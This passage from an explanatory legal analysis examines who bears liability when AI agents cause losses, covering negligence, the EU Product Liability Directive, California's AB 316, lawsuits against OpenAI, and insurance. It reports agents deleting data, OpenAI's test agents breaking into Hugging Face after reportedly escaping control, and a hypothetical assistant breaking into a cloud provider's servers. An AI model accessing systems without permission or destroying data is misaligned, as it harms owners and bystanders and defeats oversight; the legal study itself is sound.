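A claimant's own carelessness reduces the award. If a court finds the shop 40% to blame because it gave the agent far too much access and kept no separate backup, its claim for a $500,000 loss falls to $300,000. A liability cap in the contract can reduce the claim much further, because suppliers usually write these caps to cover negligence as well as breach of contract.

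### When the loss is only money

The common law limits negligence claims for pure economic loss, so a victim may recover only some of the losses from a single accident. In *Spartan Steel*, an English case from 1972, a contractor cut a power cable to a factory. The factory recovered the value of the metal spoiled in its furnace and the profit on that metal, but not the profit on the other batches it would have processed during the power cut.

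California has a similar rule. In 2019 its Supreme Court rejected claims by businesses that had lost customers when a gas leak drove residents out of a Los Angeles neighbourhood. The court feared it would have no sensible way to limit liability, since the businesses' suppliers and employees had lost money too.

The law is unsettled on whether deleted data counts as damaged property. A court that treats it as such could let the claimant recover the resulting losses, but a court that treats data as mere information may find that the whole loss is purely economic. The English Court of Appeal held in *Your Response v Datateam* (2014) that nobody can possess an electronic database the way they possess a physical object, although that case concerned an unpaid bill, not deletion.

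The consumer has the best argument, because the agent changed the contents of the consumer's own laptop. The shop's database was on a hosting company's disk, so even if the deletion damaged the disk, the shop didn't own it. The piano teacher is in the same position, and she lost income. PocketOS's rental customers would have faced the same problem in a negligence claim over their lost weekend.

Singapore law is more favorable to claimants in principle. Its courts apply the same test for a duty of care to physical damage and financial loss, so the teacher's claim wouldn't fail just because she lost only money, but she would still have to establish proximity.

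### When everybody was careful

An agent can cause harm even if nobody was careless. Suppose the best available safeguards still let through one wrong deletion in every million, and personal agents make 500 million deletions a year. About 500 deletions would go wrong each year without anyone being at fault, and the victims couldn't recover damages under negligence law. In *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, Hawthorne, a lawyer at Carter Ledyard, asks whether negligence is an adequate framework if reasonable care can't eliminate the risk to third parties.

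Existing strict liability rules rarely fill the gap. Some members of IMDA's group saw a parallel with *Rylands v Fletcher*, an 1868 English case in which water from a reservoir flooded a neighbour's mine. Under the rule from that case, landowners are liable if something dangerous escapes from their land, even if they weren't negligent. Other members were reluctant to call an agent a dangerous thing, and most refund or scheduling agents don't seem dangerous.

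An employer is also liable for an employee's carelessness at work, even if the employer did nothing wrong. If the parent's paid assistant had carelessly cancelled the bookings, the teacher could have sued the parent on that basis. Software isn't an employee and can't be negligent, so the teacher has to prove that a person or company was, which leaves her worse off than if an assistant had done the job.

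### The EU Product Liability Directive

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), known as the Product Liability Directive, is a strict liability law that makes manufacturers compensate people for damage from defective products. Software counts as a product whether it runs on the customer's device or in the cloud, and a company that develops an AI system counts as a manufacturer.

The new rules apply to products placed on the market or put into service from 9 December 2026 onwards. The original text covered products released after 9 December, but the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) corrected this to after 8 December. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to pass the necessary national laws, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853*.

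Earlier products stay under the 1985 directive, which didn't make clear whether software was a product. An agent already on sale can come under the new rules if an update changes it substantially. Replacing its model might count as a substantial change if the new model creates a new hazard or raises the risk, and the manufacturer's original risk assessment didn't foresee the change.

For the three claimants, the results differ sharply:

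- The shop gets nothing, because only natural persons can claim. An owner who traded without a company would do no better, since the directive doesn't cover data used for professional purposes.
- The consumer can claim for the photographs. If a specialist charges €900 to recover them, the manufacturer must pay that cost. Compensation for distress depends on national law.
- The piano teacher doesn't need to have bought or used the agent, so her lack of a contract doesn't matter. But she used the booking records for work, and that excludes them. If the agent had deleted her private family tree instead, she could have claimed.

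The rule for data is stricter than the rule for physical property. The directive covers damage to a laptop used both at home and for work, but it doesn't cover data used for both. A consumer who also put some family photographs on a business website might therefore lose the right to compensation for those photographs. If the consumer can restore everything from a free backup, there may be no financial loss to compensate.

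Pure economic loss doesn't trigger liability by itself either. If an agent buys the wrong camera or sends money to the wrong person, the directive doesn't cover the loss. It does cover all financial losses that result from a listed kind of damage.

### Is an agent that deletes photographs defective?

Under the directive, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires. A defective agent remains defective even if it comes with a warning that it may act unexpectedly. One of the recitals, which explain the directive's purpose, adds that a manufacturer that designs a product capable of developing unexpected behaviour should remain liable for harm that behaviour causes.

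The articles require a defect, even though the recital, read literally, would make the manufacturer pay for almost any surprising deletion. Recitals help courts interpret the articles but can't replace them. The manufacturer could therefore argue that nobody expects an agent to be perfect and that its agent deletes a wrong file only once in a million attempts. A court would then have to decide what error rate the public may expect, a figure that no EU law provides.

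The consumer may do better by criticising the agent's design. People expect a computer to keep deleted files in a recycle bin for a while, so an agent that bypasses the bin looks unsafe regardless of its error rate.

The directive also makes defects easier to prove. A claimant with a plausible case can ask the court to order the manufacturer to disclose evidence, and if the manufacturer refuses, the court should presume a defect. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant need only show that a defect, or its link to the damage, is likely. The recitals give machine learning as an example of such complexity, and claimants don't have to explain how the AI system works.

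Manufacturers can escape liability if nobody could have discovered the defect with the most advanced knowledge available, although member states may restrict this defence. It seems weak for mistaken deletions, which are already well known. A court can also reduce the award if the claimant's own negligence contributed to the damage. Manufacturers will presumably argue that anyone who kept 12,000 photographs without a backup was negligent.

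The consumer can sue the application provider and, if the model was a defective component, the model developer too. Each would be liable for the full amount, although the consumer can collect it only once. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, the importer or the manufacturer's EU representative is also liable. No contract can exclude or cap this liability, so the consumer has a stronger claim over the photographs than the shop has over the $500,000 database.

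A deployer isn't normally a manufacturer, but it becomes one if it builds an agent for its own use or substantially modifies one and puts it into service. If the shop had built its own agent and the agent wiped a customer's private photo album, the customer could claim against the shop.

A second EU law, the AI Liability Directive, would have helped the shop and the piano teacher. The Commission proposed it in 2022 to make fault-based claims easier, including claims by companies. It would have let courts order disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems and, under certain conditions, presume that a defendant's fault had caused the AI's output. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement. Claims over professional data therefore still depend on each country's rules of fault and proof.

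### California's AB 316

In California, a company cannot defend itself by arguing that the agent acted on its own. Under Assembly Bill 316, in force since 1 January 2026 (California Civil Code section 1714.46), a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI that allegedly harmed the plaintiff may not argue that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". The wording covers deployers and users as well as developers, so if the piano teacher sued in California, neither the parent nor the assistant's provider could use this defence.

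The law doesn't create a new kind of liability. Californians were already responsible for injuries they cause through a lack of ordinary care, according to an analysis for the California Legislature. The teacher would still have to prove that somebody failed to take ordinary care. Defendants can still present evidence about causation and foreseeability, and argue that somebody else was at fault. For example, the application provider could show that the shop gave its agent an unrestricted login, and the shop could point to the missing confirmation step.

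This leaves little difference between the forbidden defence and a permitted one. The parent can't avoid responsibility by saying that the agent decided to cancel those bookings, but can argue from the same facts that no reasonable person would have expected a scheduling agent to cancel a stranger's bookings. Mondaq's *California Eliminates the Autonomous AI Defense* calls the prohibition "narrow but targeted", which seems fair, because it stops defendants from blaming the agent but still lets them dispute what they should have anticipated.

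### The suits over OpenAI's test agents

The Hugging Face break-in of July 2026 led to the first prominent test of these arguments. On 29 September, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a nonprofit, sued OpenAI in San Francisco. LASST alleges that the company broke California's computer crime law, which forbids accessing a computer system "knowingly and without permission" (Bot Mutiny, *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach*, 2026). It cites AB 316 to stop OpenAI from blaming the agents, and it asks the court to prevent further hacking (Constantin, *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*, 2026). OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

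LASST may have trouble proving that OpenAI acted "knowingly", because OpenAI could say that nobody at the company knew of the break-in while it was happening. AB 316 may not help, since it removes a defence, whereas knowledge is part of what the plaintiff has to prove. A negligence claim wouldn't require proof of knowledge. The day after LASST sued, *Anthropic Flags AI Agent Liability Risks as OpenAI Faces Hacking Lawsuit* (Kovacs, 2026) reported Anthropic's warning that liability for autonomous AI was still an open legal question.

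California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, filed a larger suit on 16 November. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on two legal theories. The first is public nuisance, which covers conduct that unreasonably interferes with the health, safety or comfort of a large number of people. Bonta argues that OpenAI tested dangerous models in a flawed environment without proper oversight, and that this endangered anyone with a system connected to the internet.

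The second theory is unfair competition, which in California includes misleading the public. Bonta alleges that OpenAI promised secure test environments and close monitoring but didn't follow its own policies. According to the complaint, OpenAI has admitted that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

Bonta wants the court to order changes at OpenAI, impose civil penalties and make the company give up profits from the practices in question. OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the suit appears to single out the company over a problem that every major AI lab has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). He said OpenAI has published technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards since the incident.

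Neither theory would help the three claimants much. One deleted database or one cancelled term of lessons doesn't affect the public, and a private person can sue over a public nuisance only if it harmed them in a different way from everyone else. Private plaintiffs can sue under the unfair competition law if they have lost money or property, but they can recover only what the defendant took from them, not damages for the harm.

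The state's argument about foreseeability could matter more to later claimants. Bonta calls the break-in "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI knew its models could behave destructively and had removed safeguards for testing. If a court agrees, claimants could use the same reasoning against a company that released an agent despite knowing that it sometimes deletes the wrong data. Their case would be harder if the company had kept its safeguards in place and the agent got past them.

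## How should liability be divided among developers, deployers and users?

Existing law often leaves the loss with the person who suffered it, so lawyers and economists have proposed other ways to divide it. The lawyers in IMDA's working group weighed four aims: holding those at fault responsible, compensating victims, discouraging harmful conduct and leaving room for innovation. These aims can conflict. Making developers pay for every loss would compensate victims, but it might keep some useful agents off the market.

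### Who could have prevented the loss most cheaply?

Economists often propose placing a loss on the "cheapest cost avoider", the party that could have prevented it at the lowest cost. That party then has a reason to take the precaution, and the others don't spend money on less cost-effective ones.

In the plane ticket example from Shavit and colleagues, suppose agents buy 100 unwanted tickets to Japan a year, at $1,500 each, and that the possible precautions have these invented costs:

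| Party | Precaution | Cost per year | Mistakes prevented | Cost per mistake prevented |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model developer | More training | $2 million | 50 | $40,000 |
| Application provider | Confirmation of purchases above $200 | $30,000, including users' time | 90 | $333 |
| Users | Never letting agents buy anything | $10 million in lost convenience | 100 | $100,000 |
| Airlines | Checking that a person approved each ticket | $2.5 million | 90 | $28,000 |

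Only the confirmation step costs less than the $1,500 it saves. Even if users noticed just half of the wrong tickets, the step would cost $600 per mistake prevented. An application provider that left it out should therefore bear the loss. The comparison is a little unfair to the model developer, because better training would prevent other mistakes too.

In *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net*, a report for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, Haykel (2025) concludes that developers are often the cheapest avoiders because they control the design, the training data and the safety features. This is convincing for consumer products but fits the PocketOS case less well, where the cheapest precaution was probably for Railway to extend its existing deletion delay to requests from software. Railway was the tool provider, a party that a debate about developers, deployers and users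 can easily overlook.

In theory, the legal rule hardly matters between companies that have contracts with each other, because they can agree to move the loss to whoever can prevent it most cheaply. Herbosch (2025), in *Liability for AI Agents*, doubts that this works for agents, because a developer that can't fully predict its agent's behavior can't tell buyers what risk they are accepting. Such agreements don't work for a stranger like the piano teacher, who never had a chance to bargain.

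### Negligence for everyone

The most cautious proposal keeps negligence as the general rule. Most of IMDA's group thought the common law could deal with many cases. Ramakrishnan, writing in the *Yale Journal on Regulation*, develops a version of this proposal for companies that build foundation models, the general-purpose models behind most agents. *Rethinking Robot Liability* (2026) argues against extending strict liability, which covers dynamite users and lion tamers, to all AI harms.

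A negligence rule encourages companies to take care, because a company that takes every reasonable precaution pays nothing. It also gives potential victims a reason to protect themselves. A shop is more likely to keep a backup if it knows it will bear any loss that wasn't caused by someone's carelessness.

Herbosch points out that a negligence rule may not stop a careful company from doing too much of something risky. Suppose an agent's bookings are worth $50,000 a year to the company and its users but cost strangers $80,000 a year, even when everyone takes reasonable care. The service does more harm than good, but the company has no financial reason to stop, because a company that takes reasonable care doesn't have to pay the $80,000.

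The user's own mistakes can also defeat a claim. Suppose a user loses $10,000 and a jury finds the user half to blame, perhaps for giving the agent access to a saved credit card. By Haykel's count of American rules, the result depends on the state:

- In Alabama, Maryland, North Carolina, Virginia and the District of Columbia, the user gets nothing, and would get nothing even with 1% of the blame.
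- In 12 states, the user gets $5,000, and would get something with any share of the blame below 100%.
- In 10 states, the user gets nothing, because half the blame is enough to bar the claim.
- In 23 states, the user gets $5,000, but would get nothing with 51% of the blame.

Jurors may also shift blame onto users. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, asked 199 Americans to act as jurors in two of four invented cases, one about lost data. Participants divided the fault among the victim, the AI, its user and the company offering it, then did so again after learning that an AI can't bear legal fault. In the first round, 36% blamed the AI. In 27% to 73% of the answers that blamed it, depending on the counting method, some of that blame then moved to the victim or the user.

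Real jurors hear both sides and discuss the case, so they may decide differently. But the result casts doubt on the idea that people who blame an agent will automatically blame the company behind it. Nguyen and colleagues suggest joint and several liability for anyone who deploys or uses generative AI without reasonable care. The victim could then collect the full award from any one careless defendant, even if another was more to blame but had no money. The victim's own share of the fault would still reduce the award.

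### The deployer as employer

Some scholars argue that a business that replaces a clerk with an AI agent should pay for the agent's mistakes, as it would have to pay for a careless clerk's. Herbosch cites Mihailis Diamantis, who proposed a "labor model" of corporate liability for AI in 2023, and Anat Lior, who compared AI to an employee in 2020. The law firm Jones Walker describes a related argument by Gervais and Nay that courts already attribute intentions to corporations, which have no minds, so an agent's autonomy need not stop a court from looking for a responsible company.

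This approach is attractive because it treats a business's staff and software equally. Otherwise, the business could reduce its liability by replacing staff with software. The deployer also chose the task and profits from it, and an outsider can usually identify the deployer more easily than the company that trained the model.

However, since software can't be careless, a court would have to ask whether the same act would have been careless if a clerk had done it. Ramakrishnan treats choosing such a baseline as a problem in itself. Employers influence staff through incentives, monitoring and enforcement, but Kolt (2026), in the *Notre Dame Law Review*, warns that these might not work on agents that make uninterpretable decisions at great speed and scale. A shop can't threaten an agent with dismissal, but it can restrict the agent's access, and strict liability would give the shop a strong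 reason to do so.

Herbosch thinks the comparison with employees is misplaced because current agents are tools. Herbosch also finds strict liability too rigid for deployers and instead proposes a duty of care that rises with what the deployer knows. A doctor who understands the limits of a simple diagnostic tool should bear nearly all the responsibility for relying on it, while the owner of a self-driving car, who can't anticipate everything it might do, should bear less.

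The employer model suits businesses better than private people. Under it, the parent who asked for a lesson on Tuesdays would owe $3,000 for one reasonable request.

### Strict liability for developers

Herbosch would make developers strictly liable for the harm their agents cause, with two exceptions. A developer would not pay if the harm came from a deployer's free and informed choice. The developer would also pay less if the agent brought large benefits to people who don't pay for it, as when a self-driving car makes the roads safer for everyone. Insurance schemes or public subsidies would then cover part of the loss.

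Under this rule, a court does not have to decide how much care is reasonable. The developer weighs the costs itself, preventing a mistake when prevention costs less than the harm and paying compensation when it costs more. It also has a reason to inform deployers well, because an informed deployer takes on more of the responsibility.

American product liability law doesn't go this far. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) explains that it has moved back towards negligence for faulty designs, where the victim must show that a reasonable alternative design existed. Liability is still strict for manufacturing defects, such as a single badly made part, and Herbosch suggests treating inadequate training as a manufacturing defect. That would help the consumer who lost photographs more than the shop that paid a wrong refund, because product liability generally doesn't cover purely financial loss.

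Logue's *Enterprise Liability for (Some) AI* (March 2026) proposes reserving no-fault liability for physical injuries and imposing it on deployers as well as manufacturers. The argument depends on three conditions: the business can prevent harm at the lowest cost, consumers don't respond to the risk, and the remaining accidents are independent enough to insure. Financial advice fails the last condition because a falling market hurts every client at once. But Logue would keep strict liability for "execution failures" by financial AI. A refund of $400 instead of $40 looks much more like an execution failure than like a bad investment, so Logue's reasoning seems to support strict liability for many wrong payments.

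A more serious difficulty is that developers don't control how others use their agents. If a shop gives a scheduling agent full access to its live database, the developers could have to pay for damage caused by the shop's carelessness. Herbosch's exception for informed choices would prevent this, but a court would then have to decide how well informed the shop was, which brings back much of the argument about fault that strict liability was supposed to avoid.

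### Liability that follows control

Other proposals would assign liability case by case, according to who controlled what. *Acting with AI* (2026) looks at how a person and an AI system shared the planning. If the system was a limited tool with a defect, product liability applies. If it planned the work much as an independent contractor would, the developer can be liable. *Operational Agency* (2026) divides fault among the people and companies involved, and judges users by what they knew or could have known about the agent.

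This approach comes closest to finding the cheapest avoider, and it seems fair because nobody pays for someone else's choice. But it is slow and expensive. An expert's study of the agent's records could easily cost more than the piano teacher's $3,000, and the companies she is suing hold those records. *Acting with AI* accepts that strict liability compensates victims better when such evidence is unavailable.

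The table shows who would probably bear the loss in two of the examples.

| Rule | The ticket to Japan | The piano teacher's $3,000 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Negligence for everyone | The user, unless a company left out a reasonable step | The teacher, unless she proves that somebody was careless |
| Deployer as employer | The user, because the rule protects outsiders | The teacher, unless the rule covers private users |
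| Strict liability for developers | The developers | The developers |
| Liability that follows control | Probably the application provider, which could have required approval | Whoever the records point to |

### Alice's assistant under two regimes

IMDA's group compared negligence with strict liability in the case of Alice, whose AI assistant breaks into a cloud provider's servers. The provider loses money. The assistant also exposes customers' data, and some of those customers become victims of identity theft.

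Under negligence, these victims have to show that somebody was careless. The browser tool did what the agent told it to, so its provider is at fault only if the tool should have blocked the actions that led to the break-in. The application provider was responsible for testing whether the assistant follows instructions, and it may well have done so. Alice's instructions were sensible. The cloud provider had industry-standard security, though the group wondered whether companies will eventually have to guard against agents in particular. The group concluded that everyone may have taken reasonable care, in which case the victims would recover nothing.

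Under strict liability, the model developer, the application provider and any deployer could share responsibility from the start. A victim could claim from any of them, and the company that paid could recover part of the payment from the others according to how much each controlled. Because disputes over those shares would be slow and technical, the law might name one company to pay first. Victims would get their money sooner, but the companies would still have to prove to each other who caused the loss.

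Some members worried about moral hazard: users might supervise their agents less if somebody else pays for the errors. Members also objected that strict liability treats companies that test carefully the same as those that don't. It does for a single claim, but companies whose agents make fewer errors pay less over a year. If two companies' agents each carry out a million tasks a year and every error costs $500, a company with an error rate of 1 in 100,000 tasks pays $5,000, and one with a rate of 1 in 10,000 pays $50,000.

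The concern about open-ended liability is harder to answer because one agent can harm many strangers. The group discussed limiting strict liability to high-risk uses or consumer products, capping the amount, or covering only victims within one or two steps of the agent. The cloud provider might count as one step away and its customers as two.

Neither regime removes differences in bargaining power, so IMDA's group suggested simpler dispute procedures for consumers, record-keeping duties, and legal presumptions that make claims easier to prove. Haykel proposes presuming the developer liable if a victim shows that an agent departed from published, peer-reviewed reliability methods or industry best practice. The developer could rebut that presumption by showing that it had met the applicable standards or, where there were none, had used reasonable safeguards.

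### When everyone was careful

The hardest case is a loss that nobody foresaw and reasonable care would not have prevented. Such cases may be rarer than they seem. Under *Operational Agency*, a harm counts as unforeseeable only if neither the developer's reasonable inquiries nor the agent's own processing identified the risk. Alice's assistant described the break-in as a high-impact action in its reasoning, so its developer could hardly call the risk unforeseeable. In *How Rogue AI May Shape Corporate Liability, Responsibility*, Monroy expects that jurors may treat an AI's unexpected conduct as evidence of inadequate safeguards.

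A test based on the agent's records could encourage developers to prefer agents that record fewer risks, because the law would treat a developer as knowing about the risks its agent recorded. Courts could counter this by holding missing records against the developer. Herbosch argues that the duty of care for developers and deployers should include keeping logs.

If the loss was unforeseeable, the usual argument that liability prevents harm is weaker, because nobody could have taken a specific precaution. Strict liability might still encourage developers to look for unknown dangers or release agents more slowly, but compensation and fairness matter more. IMDA's group would consider who benefits from the agent, what the companies disclosed and whether relying on the agent was reasonable.

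These factors favour a stranger over a customer. The piano teacher got no benefit from the parent's assistant and no warning about it. If 500 out of 500 million deletions a year go wrong despite reasonable care, and each costs a stranger $3,000, the total loss is $1.5 million, or 0.3 cents per deletion. The companies could add that to their prices without anyone noticing, while $3,000 is a serious loss for the teacher. A shop that bought an agent knowing its limits has a weaker case, since it could have limited the agent's access, kept a backup or bought insurance.

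A compensation fund could pay victims regardless of who was at fault. Haykel cites two examples. The American fund for vaccine injuries has paid out more than $4 billion since the 1980s, and a fund for oil spills pays victims when the polluter won't, then tries to recover the money from the polluter. The oil spill model seems better suited to agents because careless companies still pay. Either kind of fund would need data on how often agents cause losses, which nobody has. If joining were voluntary, the companies with the safest agents might stay out to avoid paying for losses caused by other companies' agents.

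### Should meeting a standard protect a company?

Shavit and colleagues hope that developers, deployers and users will agree on baseline practices, so that after an accident it is clear who did not follow them. It is less clear how the law should treat a company that followed them all. Compliance could be a complete defence, evidence of care, or irrelevant.

Suppose a company's agent makes a million deletions a year and just meets a standard of one error per 1,000. Each of its 1,000 errors costs a customer $100, so customers lose $100,000 a year. The company could cut the errors by 90% by spending $50,000 a year, which would save its customers $90,000.

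- If compliance is a complete defence, the company pays for no errors either way, so it has no legal reason to spend the $50,000.
- If compliance is evidence of care, the improvement pays for itself only if the company expects to lose more than 56% of the claims.
- If compliance is irrelevant and liability is strict, the improvement cuts the company's costs from $100,000 to $60,000.

The choice also affects testing. If compliance with the standard is a complete defence, a company has reason to run only the tests the standard requires and to keep quiet about errors it finds later. If compliance is irrelevant under a negligence rule, passing a test doesn't help the company in court, but a bad result can still count against it. Strict liability makes bad results less damaging in court, because the claimant doesn't have to prove fault.

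Two American bills from 2025 would have limited developers' liability in exchange for outside certification or published documentation. According to Haykel, California's SB 813 would have given certified developers a defence against claims for personal injury or property damage. The federal RISE Act would have protected developers who published detailed documentation from liability for errors when licensed professionals, such as doctors or lawyers, used their products. The professionals would have been responsible instead.

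Haykel objects that a certifier's tests may become obsolete within weeks or months, and that officials may lack the expertise to notice. Operator had passed OpenAI's own checks before it bought Fowler's eggs. Haykel therefore suggests narrower protection, such as a cap on damages or immunity only from claims by customers who chose to use the agent. That immunity would block the shop's claim, because the shop chose to use the agent, but not the piano teacher's.

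Treating compliance as evidence of care seems the best of the three options under a negligence rule, and it has precedent. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), an American appeals court held the owners of two tugboats liable for lacking working radios, although most tugs didn't carry them, because an entire industry can be too slow to adopt a precaution. For agents, compliance should count as evidence only if the standard covers the type of action that went wrong, so a test of how an agent handles refunds shouldn't count when the failure was a deletion. The company should also lose the benefit if it withheld test results or failed to report known errors, since otherwise certification would give it a reason to stop looking for errors.

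### What insurance can and cannot do

Liability rules help victims only if the liable company can pay. A small application provider may not have $500,000 to pay a claim, but insurance can cover it. An insurer can also demand safeguards and charge more to cover agents that delete data without a delay.

But liability insurance pays only when the insured company is legally liable. If the law requires fault and nobody was careless, the piano teacher gets nothing from the companies' insurers. A shop can buy a policy that covers its own losses regardless of who is to blame, although the payout won't restore a deleted database.

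Agents can also be hard to insure because many of them can fail at once. Suppose 10,000 shops each have a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of losing a $500,000 database, and each pays an annual premium of $100. The insurer collects $1 million a year and expects one claim. If the losses are independent, it will face more than five claims in a year only about once in 1,700 years. But if the shops all use the same model and a faulty update deletes the databases of 2% of them, the insurer owes $100 million, or 100 years of premiums. Logue's insurability condition excludes this kind of shared risk.

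Until recently, many insurance policies neither mentioned nor excluded AI, which lawyers call "silent" cover. Fenwick's *The End of ‘Silent AI’?* suggests that silent cover may be ending. *Insurer Interest in AI Coverage Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026) reported in August that insurers appeared to be preparing to exclude AI risks. By November, exclusions were spreading through general liability policies and errors-and-omissions policies (which cover professional mistakes), according to *Why your clients probably aren’t covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026).

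Many companies may not have noticed that insurers are excluding AI from their cover. Erin Kenneally told Hinton (2026), in *AI Exclusions Are Spreading*, that most companies have no AI-specific policy and that insurers are removing AI from policies faster than they are adding it. Kenneally's company sells evidence for pricing AI risk, so she has a financial interest in the problem, but Lucas also writes that most clients haven't checked their cover.

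Older policies can be unclear even without an exclusion. Rosanes (2026), in *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply*, warns that conventional policies were not designed for agents and that disputes may already be forming. Cyber insurers, for example, spent years defining what counts as a hack, and Claims Journal's *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (2026) reports that agents are raising new questions about when a policy should pay. At PocketOS, the company's own agent used a valid token, rather than an intruder breaking in, so a policy that covers break-ins might not have paid.

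In *Arising Out of AI?*, Lyons (2026) expects insurance exclusions for AI to cause disputes of their own. If an agent drafts a refund of $400 instead of $40 and a tired worker approves it, the insurer could blame the AI and the shop could blame the worker. A shop should ask its insurer whether such cases are covered before it uses an agent.

New companies are trying to fill the gap, including the startup behind the AIUC-1 certificate and Harbor, a San Francisco company that had raised $10 million by October 2026. Harbor plans to monitor all of a customer's agents, block bad calls before they run and cover the remaining risk with its own money, according to Insurance Business' *AI exclusions are spreading* (2026). An insurer that can block calls has both the means and a reason to prevent losses, which makes it a good candidate for the cheapest avoider. But $10 million would replace only 20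 databases at $500,000 each, so Harbor would presumably need the backing of much larger insurers to cover many shops that use the same model.
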